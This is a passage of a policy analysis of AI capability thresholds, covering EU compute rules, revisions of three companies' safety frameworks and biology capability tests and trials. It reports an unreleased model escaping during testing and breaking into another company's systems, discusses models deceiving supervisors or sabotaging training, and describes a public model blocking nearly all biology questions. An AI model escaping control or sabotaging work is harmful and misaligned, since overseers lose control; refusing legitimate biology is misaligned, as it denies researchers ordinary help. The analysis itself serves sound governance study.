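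The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in summer 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the median forecast of 77 models for the end of 2026 is right, and all of them fall under the Act, there will be about two models for each member of staff. Testing a model seriously for whether it helps with weapons or hacking can take a whole team weeks. The unit will therefore have to choose which models above the threshold to test, and the law does not provide a standard for choosing.

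The EU's compute threshold stopped singling out frontier models in the second half of 2024, when the number of models above it passed the 20 that Erben and colleagues consider manageable. By December 2024 at the latest, when DeepSeek released V3, the threshold no longer covered every model as capable as the best of 2023. Both dates are about a year after the political agreement and before the duties began to apply in August 2025. The revision lag has reached two years and is still growing.

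The Commission probably left the threshold unchanged mainly to avoid choosing between raising and lowering it. France and Germany wanted a higher number, while DeepSeek's success was an argument for a lower one. The Commission may also have been reluctant to raise the threshold shortly before August 2026, because companies were preparing for that date and a late change would have rewarded those that had prepared least. Raising it would also have removed models from supervision in the same year that several AI systems showed dangerous hacking abilities.

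### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept most of these criticisms in GovAI's *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of compute thresholds. They call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and say regulators should not use it alone to decide which precautions a developer must take. They would use it to select models for notification and testing, and base the precautions on the results. They also expected regulators to update the numbers and add other measures. Heim co-wrote the European study that recommended 10^26, so this defence does not depend on keeping any particular threshold.

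No other measure has matched compute's practical advantages. The main one is that developers can estimate it in advance. Erben and colleagues think that one to three weeks before the main training run starts, when there is no model yet to benchmark, a company is reasonably sure that it will cross the threshold. Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers, who give the fullest account of how the measure has weakened, still expect new abilities to appear first in the most expensive models.

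Critics reply that a bad filter does harm even if a better test follows it. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) examined the AI Act for CERRE, a Brussels research centre. The centre's summary, *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, warns that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models without reliably capturing the level of risk. A developer that gets its results from one very large training run takes on duties that a rival using distillation avoids, even if their models are equally dangerous. Amazon and Microsoft, both CERRE members, supported the project and have an interest in lighter rules, but DeepSeek and GPT-5 show that the criticism is sound.

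The filter argument works much better for false alarms than for misses. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some testing and paperwork and may be able to rebut the presumption. But no second stage follows for a dangerous model below the threshold, because nobody has to notify the regulator. Under the AI Act, catching such a model depends on the Commission noticing and designating it, or on the Commission's scientific panel raising an alert. Both require people to follow new releases closely and test models that nobody had to report, which is work that a compute threshold was supposed to save.

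## AI companies' risk categories and capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

AI companies can change their own safety policies without a legislature's approval, and they often do. Anthropic put nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025.

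A company may change a threshold because models have exceeded it, because the wording never worked, or because the company wants more freedom. In these three frameworks, the first reason is the least common.

### Anthropic's first safety levels

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed an early ability to act on its own. Each level required its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It left ASL-4 and higher largely undefined, but committed to writing the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

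One trigger for ASL-3 was autonomous replication, meaning that a model could get money and computing power, copy itself onto other machines and evade attempts to shut it down. Anthropic dropped this trigger in version 2.0, on 15 October 2024, 13 months after it first published the policy. The same abilities became a "checkpoint", which would prompt only further testing and faster work on safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had chosen replication in order to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, so by this account the threshold was badly specified from the start.

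Anthropic also dropped its safety buffer. Under version 1.0, it tested models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model barely passed at 10 units, the danger would begin at about 60, and Anthropic would test again at 40, before reaching that level.

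The calculation requires a test that gives its warning exactly six times too early, and nobody could build one. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the fixed number with a requirement to estimate informally how further training and research would change a model's abilities.

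Anthropic dropped its list of pre-specified tests at the same time. It had found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or give a warning too soon. Instead, the company would have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new approach "more flexible and nuanced". It was more flexible, but outsiders find it much harder to show that a positive case is too weak than that a company has failed a fixed test.

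Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could do AI research, since such models might speed up progress so much that safety testing could not keep pace. Five and a half months later, in version 2.1, Anthropic split this threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and AI R&D-5 when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress overall. The split fixed a poor definition, because these are very different abilities. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

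In the same version, Anthropic withdrew its promise to write each level's tests one level ahead. It said the rule added needless complexity because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. That may be true, but the promise was 18 months old and about to become burdensome for the first time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards 52 days later, when the original promise would have required a set of ASL-4 tests. The new thresholds partly replaced those tests, and Anthropic agreed to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change still loosened the policy, because reconsidering the list is a weaker requirement than having the tests ready.

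### The insider exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote about which potential model thieves its ASL-3 security standard does not cover. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated the standard.

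Anthropic called this a minor revision and justified it by the threats the standard was meant to address. The main threat was biological and chemical weapons. In Anthropic's scenario, the harm comes from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick anyone can copy to defeat the filters) than from theft. Few employees would be capable of stealing a model in any case. For AI R&D-4, the scenario was a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

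Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected at the time that the change might be far from minor. Nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees had access to systems that process weights, and at an AI company they could include much of the technical staff. He also objected to the timing, because a safety policy has little force if a company can weaken a requirement in the last few days before it has to meet it.

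Anthropic's argument about theft also overlooks the possibility that a thief publishes the weights. The company that runs a model can patch a jailbreak, but published weights give everyone a permanent copy, and anyone can then remove the safeguards. The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 had shown that one copy is enough. A single dishonest employee could therefore cause the scenario that worried Anthropic, in which large numbers of people use an unfiltered model.

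The old text was arguably badly specified because it required something close to impossible. Some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs, and it is extremely hard to stop a determined and technically skilled person from misusing that access. Few people would have complained if Anthropic had reached that conclusion in October 2024, when it first set out which attackers the standard covered.

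But the old text stood for seven months, and no known event in that time made insiders less dangerous. The edit came when the standard was about to apply, which fits loosening the standard better than correcting it. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed the threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company could already meet the old standard on 14 May. If it could not, the edit removed an obstacle to releasing Opus 4; otherwise, the edit gave it almost no benefit.

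Anthropic publicly recorded the change and its reasons, and later reintroduced a weaker version of the idea of guarding against insiders. Its 2026 policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, every frontier developer show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to do this unilaterally.

### OpenAI's shorter list

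OpenAI's first framework, published on 18 December 2023, covered four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. It would release a model only if its ratings after safeguards were medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

On 15 April 2025, after 16 months, OpenAI reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical. It said the lower two had played no part in how it ran its safety work, so this change corrected a poor design. OpenAI also began rating a model's abilities alone, where in 2023 it had rated the model together with its safeguards. An internal advisory group now judges separately whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. To do this, the group has to weigh an argument, as Anthropic's leaders had been doing since October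 2024.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework altogether. It said it would handle the danger through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of influence operations. The decision follows from the five criteria OpenAI adopted for its main list in the same document, because propaganda usually causes harm slowly and that harm is hard to measure.

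Persuasion was also the first category in which OpenAI's models rose above low. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o just inside medium for persuasion and low for everything else. By early 2025, its models' written arguments scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of people's in the company's tests. Under the old rules, a high rating would have blocked a release. No model is known to have reached that rating, and no event had shown the category to be mistaken, so removing the category counts as a loosening, though someone who accepts the five criteria would say it corrected an early mistake.

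The 2025 framework also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Other companies had similar clauses. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless and clearly bad developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research centre GovAI, reports that the company broadened this exception in October 2024 to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025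 that its adherence might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Within six months, all three companies had made their promises depend partly on what competitors did.

### Manipulation and replication

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision on persuasion, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, probably causing severe harm. The company said the addition came from its research into how generative AI can manipulate people.

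Google DeepMind's list had lacked this category for 16 months. OpenAI had been tracking persuasion before Google DeepMind wrote its first list, so the omission is better described as a weakness in the original list than as a result of newer technology. The two decisions of 2025 show how much a category's inclusion depends on the test a company applies. OpenAI required measurable harm on the scale of a major disaster, while Google DeepMind was willing to list the danger while methods for measuring it were still immature.

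Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all demoted self-replication within six months, starting with Anthropic in October 2024. Google DeepMind's first framework had included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself. The company dropped that threshold in February 2025, after less than nine months, and began to look instead for models capable of deceiving the people who supervise them. In April 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication to a secondary list for research.

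Anthropic explained that the first version of its threshold caught abilities that were not yet dangerous, and the same may well be true of the others. But the underlying worry remained that a model might escape the environment its developer controls. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did not set up an independent copy of itself, so it is unclear whether it would have met any of the old replication thresholds. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

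OpenAI responded with new rules before it had a new framework. It made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. The monitoring system samples every token the model produces, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. Such a rule is quick to write because it compares models with a known one instead of describing a dangerous ability, but outsiders can't easily tell which unreleased models it covers.

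### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of the RSP, whose basic scheme was then 29 months old. It stopped defining the safeguards for future safety levels and removed its commitment to pause if it could not keep risk acceptably low. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and used the old labels only to describe safeguards already in place.

The new policy has a table with three columns: capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do. Several of Anthropic's former promises moved to the third column, including security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, which the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4.

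Anthropic gave evidence that some of its more ambitious goals had been out of reach. It cited RAND, which had described its own top security level, designed to withstand the most capable national intelligence services, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

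The rewrite also changed the list of dangers. Anthropic divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel kinds, and added AI systems that might sabotage the work of people who depend on them, for example by interfering with how a company trains its next model. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under "active assessment" but never made a full category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals and suggested that Anthropic no longer thought such attacks likely to be catastrophic. Within months, several developers were restricting models because of their hacking abilities.

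Anthropic also dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold, which models had come close to reaching. On 10 February it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. Two weeks later, less than 11 months after introducing the threshold, Anthropic adopted a new policy that kept only a higher one, close to the old AI R&D-5.

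Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already volunteered to write sabotage risk reports for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, so part of this work continued, but Anthropic no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable. The change was partly a response to the threshold becoming hard to apply, but it also loosened Anthropic's obligations.

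### Four attempts at one threshold

Anthropic revised the remaining research threshold twice more within five months. Version 3.0 described an AI system that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. On 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic specified that it meant the first.

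The policy's own example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold total gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much. Now suppose that AI makes researchers so productive that methods improve ninefold in a year, twice the normal progress in methods, while computing power still grows threefold. The total gain is 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of normal progress, so the threshold has not been reached.

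On 8 July, 14 weeks later, Anthropic revised the threshold again to settle a harder case. AI tools might double the speed of research just as other sources of progress dried up. Progress would then appear steady but be twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold was meant to detect AI progress feeding on itself and accelerating. To meet the threshold, progress now has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such help. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

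Each revision addressed a real question, and the February wording was clearly poor. But the July version also made the threshold harder to reach. The baseline had been fixed as progress from 2018 to 2024, and it became the fastest sustained progress so far without significant help from AI. If progress sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, as Anthropic was fairly confident it had, that could raise the baseline.

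Models were already close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported that its leading measures showed an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low on 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then, one week after its latest wording took effect. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold in a year, against the required 81-fold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

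Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that any current model had caused a doubling. The policy permits this because its wording, "observe or expect", covers forecasts. Forecasts have an advantage over benchmarks, which show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic conceded in the prospectus that it had in the past noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

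The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check unpublished forecasts. Anthropic withheld some of its predictions about future models, saying they could help competitors. It did not specify which models it meant or when it expected them. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Between these two revisions, on 26 May, Anthropic also rewrote its three-month-old threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. A model now reaches the threshold if it lets a hypothetical team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The team has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and is trying to build a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. To keep ordinary AI tools from gradually moving the comparison, Anthropic suggests in a footnote imagining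 a world with only the best models of 2023.

This description is more exact than most companies', and its fixed baseline should not go out of date quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that the threshold now ignores every other way a model could help. For instance, a model might let a team find a route to a weapon that needs no leading specialist.

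### Sorting the changes

The table sorts fifteen of the main changes by apparent cause. "Loosened" means that the company relaxed a commitment and that the new text does not fix any known failure.

| Change | Date | Age of old text | Stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: replication becomes a checkpoint | Oct 2024 | 13 months | Original level did not need ASL-3 safeguards | Badly specified |
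| Anthropic: fixed tests and sixfold buffer dropped | Oct 2024 | 13 months | Tests change quickly; buffer unpredictable | Badly specified |
| Anthropic: AI research threshold split | Mar 2025 | 5½ months | Two distinct abilities | Badly specified |
| Anthropic: no duty to write next level's tests early | Mar 2025 | 18 months | Needless complexity | Loosened |
| OpenAI: low and medium levels dropped | Apr 2025 | 16 months | No role in its safety work | Badly specified |
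| OpenAI: persuasion dropped | Apr 2025 | 16 months | Other policies cover it | Loosened |
| OpenAI: clause on rivals added | Apr 2025 | 16 months | Rivals may release without safeguards | Loosened |
| Anthropic: insiders excluded | May 2025 | 7 months | Main threats do not depend on them | Loosened |
| Google DeepMind: manipulation added | Sept 2025 | 16 months | New research on manipulation | Badly specified |
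| Google DeepMind: doubling figure removed | Sept 2025 | 7½ months | Sharper definitions | Loosened |
| Anthropic: future levels and pause promise dropped | Feb 2026 | 29 months | Unclear tests, rivals, politics | Partly overtaken, partly loosened |
| Anthropic: AI R&D-4 dropped | Feb 2026 | 11 months | Part of the general rewrite | Partly overtaken, partly loosened |
| Anthropic: nuclear and radiological weapons dropped | Feb 2026 | 29 months | None given | Loosened |
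| Anthropic: automated research threshold reworded twice | Apr and July 2026 | 5 and 14 weeks | Ambiguous wording | Badly specified |
| Anthropic: novel weapons threshold reworded | May 2026 | 3 months | Closer match to the threat | Badly specified |

Seven of the fifteen changes fixed a bad specification and six loosened a commitment. Only two were made even partly because models had outpaced the old text, and both also loosened it. Zhu's broader comparison, which counted smaller edits at seven developers, found that an even larger share of changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

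Few thresholds were overtaken, partly because the companies set most of them well above the models of the time and described them in ordinary language. As a model approached a threshold, staff had to decide what a phrase such as "entry-level researcher" meant, and the wording proved inadequate before the model had clearly crossed the threshold. Anthropic's revision dates support this explanation. Its thresholds for automated research lasted five and a half months, eleven months, five weeks and fourteen weeks before it revised them, and the shortest-lived were in 2026, when its models were closest to the thresholds.

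### Arguments in place of levels

All three companies began with thresholds tied to required safeguards, and Anthropic has moved furthest from that design. In most rows of its new table, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models will not make a particular catastrophe significantly more likely. It sets out its own reasoning in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These cover the company's models together, including important ones it uses only internally, and must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists targets with dates, which Anthropic calls public goals and not hard commitments.

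Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that he expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for making it seem more binding than it was. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work.

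Williams and Freund explain how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a high threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A Risk Report doesn't automatically trigger these consequences, which makes it easier for a company to be candid about danger. An argument can also include evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, unlike a fixed list of tests.

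The objection is that how much an argument constrains a company depends on who judges it, and in most cases the company does. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as a good argument, and says that outside bodies should ultimately decide, but its policy requires outside review only in some circumstances. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have drawn public attention and perhaps moved governments to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway would do much less to bring about either.

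They first viewed the rewrite negatively but came to see it more positively, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. They still wanted firmer commitments, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

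Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was less forgiving, since people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. In his later article, he wrote that he took such policies seriously but no longer literally. He expects a company to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but wants a much stronger justification when a release is pending, and thinks they should accept some real disadvantage to keep rules that have come to seem foolish. The insider exclusion does not meet that standard, even if Anthropic's reasoning was correct.

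The first Risk Reports give both sides some evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic rated one of its risks as very low. In August it revised the February rating to low, because the first report had overlooked the platforms on which contractors chat with models to produce training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real danger, but said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. A careful argument for safety can therefore still omit a whole part of the business. But the next report disclosed the error, and Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, was impressed by how much Anthropic revealed voluntarily.

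METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the February report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Nine months later, Anthropic based its threshold determination on that possibility. The outside reviewers could catch the omission because Anthropic had written down its reasoning, and they would have had much less to examine if it had only stated that a model was below AI R&D-4.

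Some of the non-binding goals have produced work on schedule. Anthropic aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself chose the goal, set the date and judged the result.

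When Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met that November, the policy did not require it to stop anything. It called for extensive logging of AI development, ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and outside review of its reports. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security work could keep up. Defenders of the new policy can say that Anthropic paused without a binding promise, which critics had feared it would not do. Critics can reply that, with no conditions agreed in advance, the company can resume releases whenever it chooses.

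In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed taking part of that choice away from companies. He called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories with access like that of employees. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. They could judge its arguments independently, but until a law requires them, Anthropic decides how long they stay.

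## Dangerous-capability tests that models outgrew, 2024 to 2026

A capability threshold is only useful if the developer can tell whether a model has reached it. Most trigger tests are sets of questions or short tasks, and at first low scores on them were enough to rule out the danger. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests and most of its tests of autonomous research, so the scores were of little use when the company had to decide about safeguards.

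### What a pass and a fail can show

A trigger test is easier than the dangerous task, so a developer learns more from a fail than from a pass, and a pass becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 99 per cent of the time. If half of all harmless models also pass, a fail lowers the chance of danger to about 0.2 per cent and a pass raises it to 18 per cent. If 95 per cent of harmless models pass a few generations later, the chance of danger after a pass is still about 10 per cent, and hardly any model fails, though a fail would still be reassuring.

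Models take longer to outgrow a harder test, but a model that fails a very hard test may still be dangerous, because an attacker may not need that much skill. The ideal test would be exactly as hard as the dangerous task, and nobody knows how to build one.

Low scores can also understate what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had not used basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Scores can also be too low because testers count refusals as wrong answers, in which case the company does not learn what someone could get from the model by defeating its safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests, found that Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in two of its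 biology tests, but did better than almost every other model on the questions they answered. Because of refusals, Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a version of the model without safety training, though even that version occasionally refuses.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known trigger test in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and a Brazilian university released in April 2025. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image.

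Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Virologists, scored the same way, averaged 22.1 per cent. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

The marking explains much of why that score looks low for experts. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time will get a seven-statement question entirely right only 21 per cent of the time (0.8 to the seventh power), if the errors are independent. At 90 per cent per statement, the score more than doubles, to 48 per cent. A model that scores twice as high as the experts may therefore be making half as many mistakes on individual statements, which is a real advantage but a smaller one than the scores suggest.

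OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent in April 2025 and beat 94 per cent of the virologists on questions matched to their specialities, according to eWeek. The table combines the launch results with later ones from *Biological weapons development* on TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous abilities, and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it offers only to vetted users. The testers used different settings, so gaps of a few points mean little.

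| Test-taker | Model released | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | – | 22.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 31 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58 |

A model released six months before the test had already beaten the experts, so the test was out of date on the day it appeared as a way to rule out expert-level knowledge of virology in the leading models. The American compute threshold for biology models was similarly out of date on the day President Biden signed it. The virology test would have been useful earlier. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on the test's text-only questions, and finds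 that the top score rose more than fourfold, to about twice the experts' level. The best model at the start of that period must therefore have scored no more than about half as well as the experts.

Models still get about four in ten questions wrong, so the test is not saturated. But it stopped helping with the safety decision once models passed the experts' score of 22.1 per cent. Anthropic still uses that score to decide whether a result is "notable", and every model in the table exceeds it.

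The test has become unreliable even for ranking the best models. In 2026 Anthropic updated its version to support newer models' reasoning settings, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59 to 55 per cent, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56 to 59. Anthropic did not think the differences reflected the models' ability to help with weapons.

Anthropic's other automated tests for known biological weapons have similar problems. On two longer virology tasks, where the company considers any score above 0.80 notable, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. A third test measures whether a model can design genetic material that evades screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic doubts that the scores show whether a design would work, because the automatic marking can reject valid approaches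 and accept useless ones. The company plans to drop the test.

### Safeguards without proof in 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceeded the experts' score in February 2025, but Anthropic still concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company started preparing the safeguards anyway because it expected a coming model to need them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and for the first time could not rule out that a model had reached its biological threshold. Under its policy, that uncertainty required ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company turned them on as a precaution, because it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them. The decision was based partly on small trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help did notably better.

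Eight weeks later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI also did this as a precaution, and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

For 20 months after first publishing its biological threshold, Anthropic could rule out that its models had reached it. OpenAI could do the same for 19 months. Both thresholds still worked in 2025, because each led to stronger safeguards, but the tests had gone out of date because they could no longer show whether a model had reached the threshold.

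This approach requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it without safeguards, which is sensible when a mistake could kill many people. But a company can also keep strong protections in place for years without learning whether they are necessary, and those protections hinder biologists doing legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model for the general public, in 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

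Precaution also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors. But in February 2026 it said it was in a "zone of ambiguity" and conceded that its own uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action.

### Trials with novices

The most direct way out of that zone is to test what novices can do with a model in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

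The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Only four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). More of the group with models succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average. In a post hoc analysis of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

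The trial was too small to show whether models helped, because the work proved much harder than expected. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and a panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual rate without models was 6.6 per cent. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent. A standard calculation suggests that an 80 per cent chance would have required roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

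The organisers got more information from the same number of people by measuring partial progress. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with models than in the group without. This is consistent with models helping people to start and continue the tasks, even if few finished in eight weeks.

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect on desk-based tasks. Its 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts' average on three of the four sets that had one. Models working alone often did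 better still, so the novices were not getting all they could from them.

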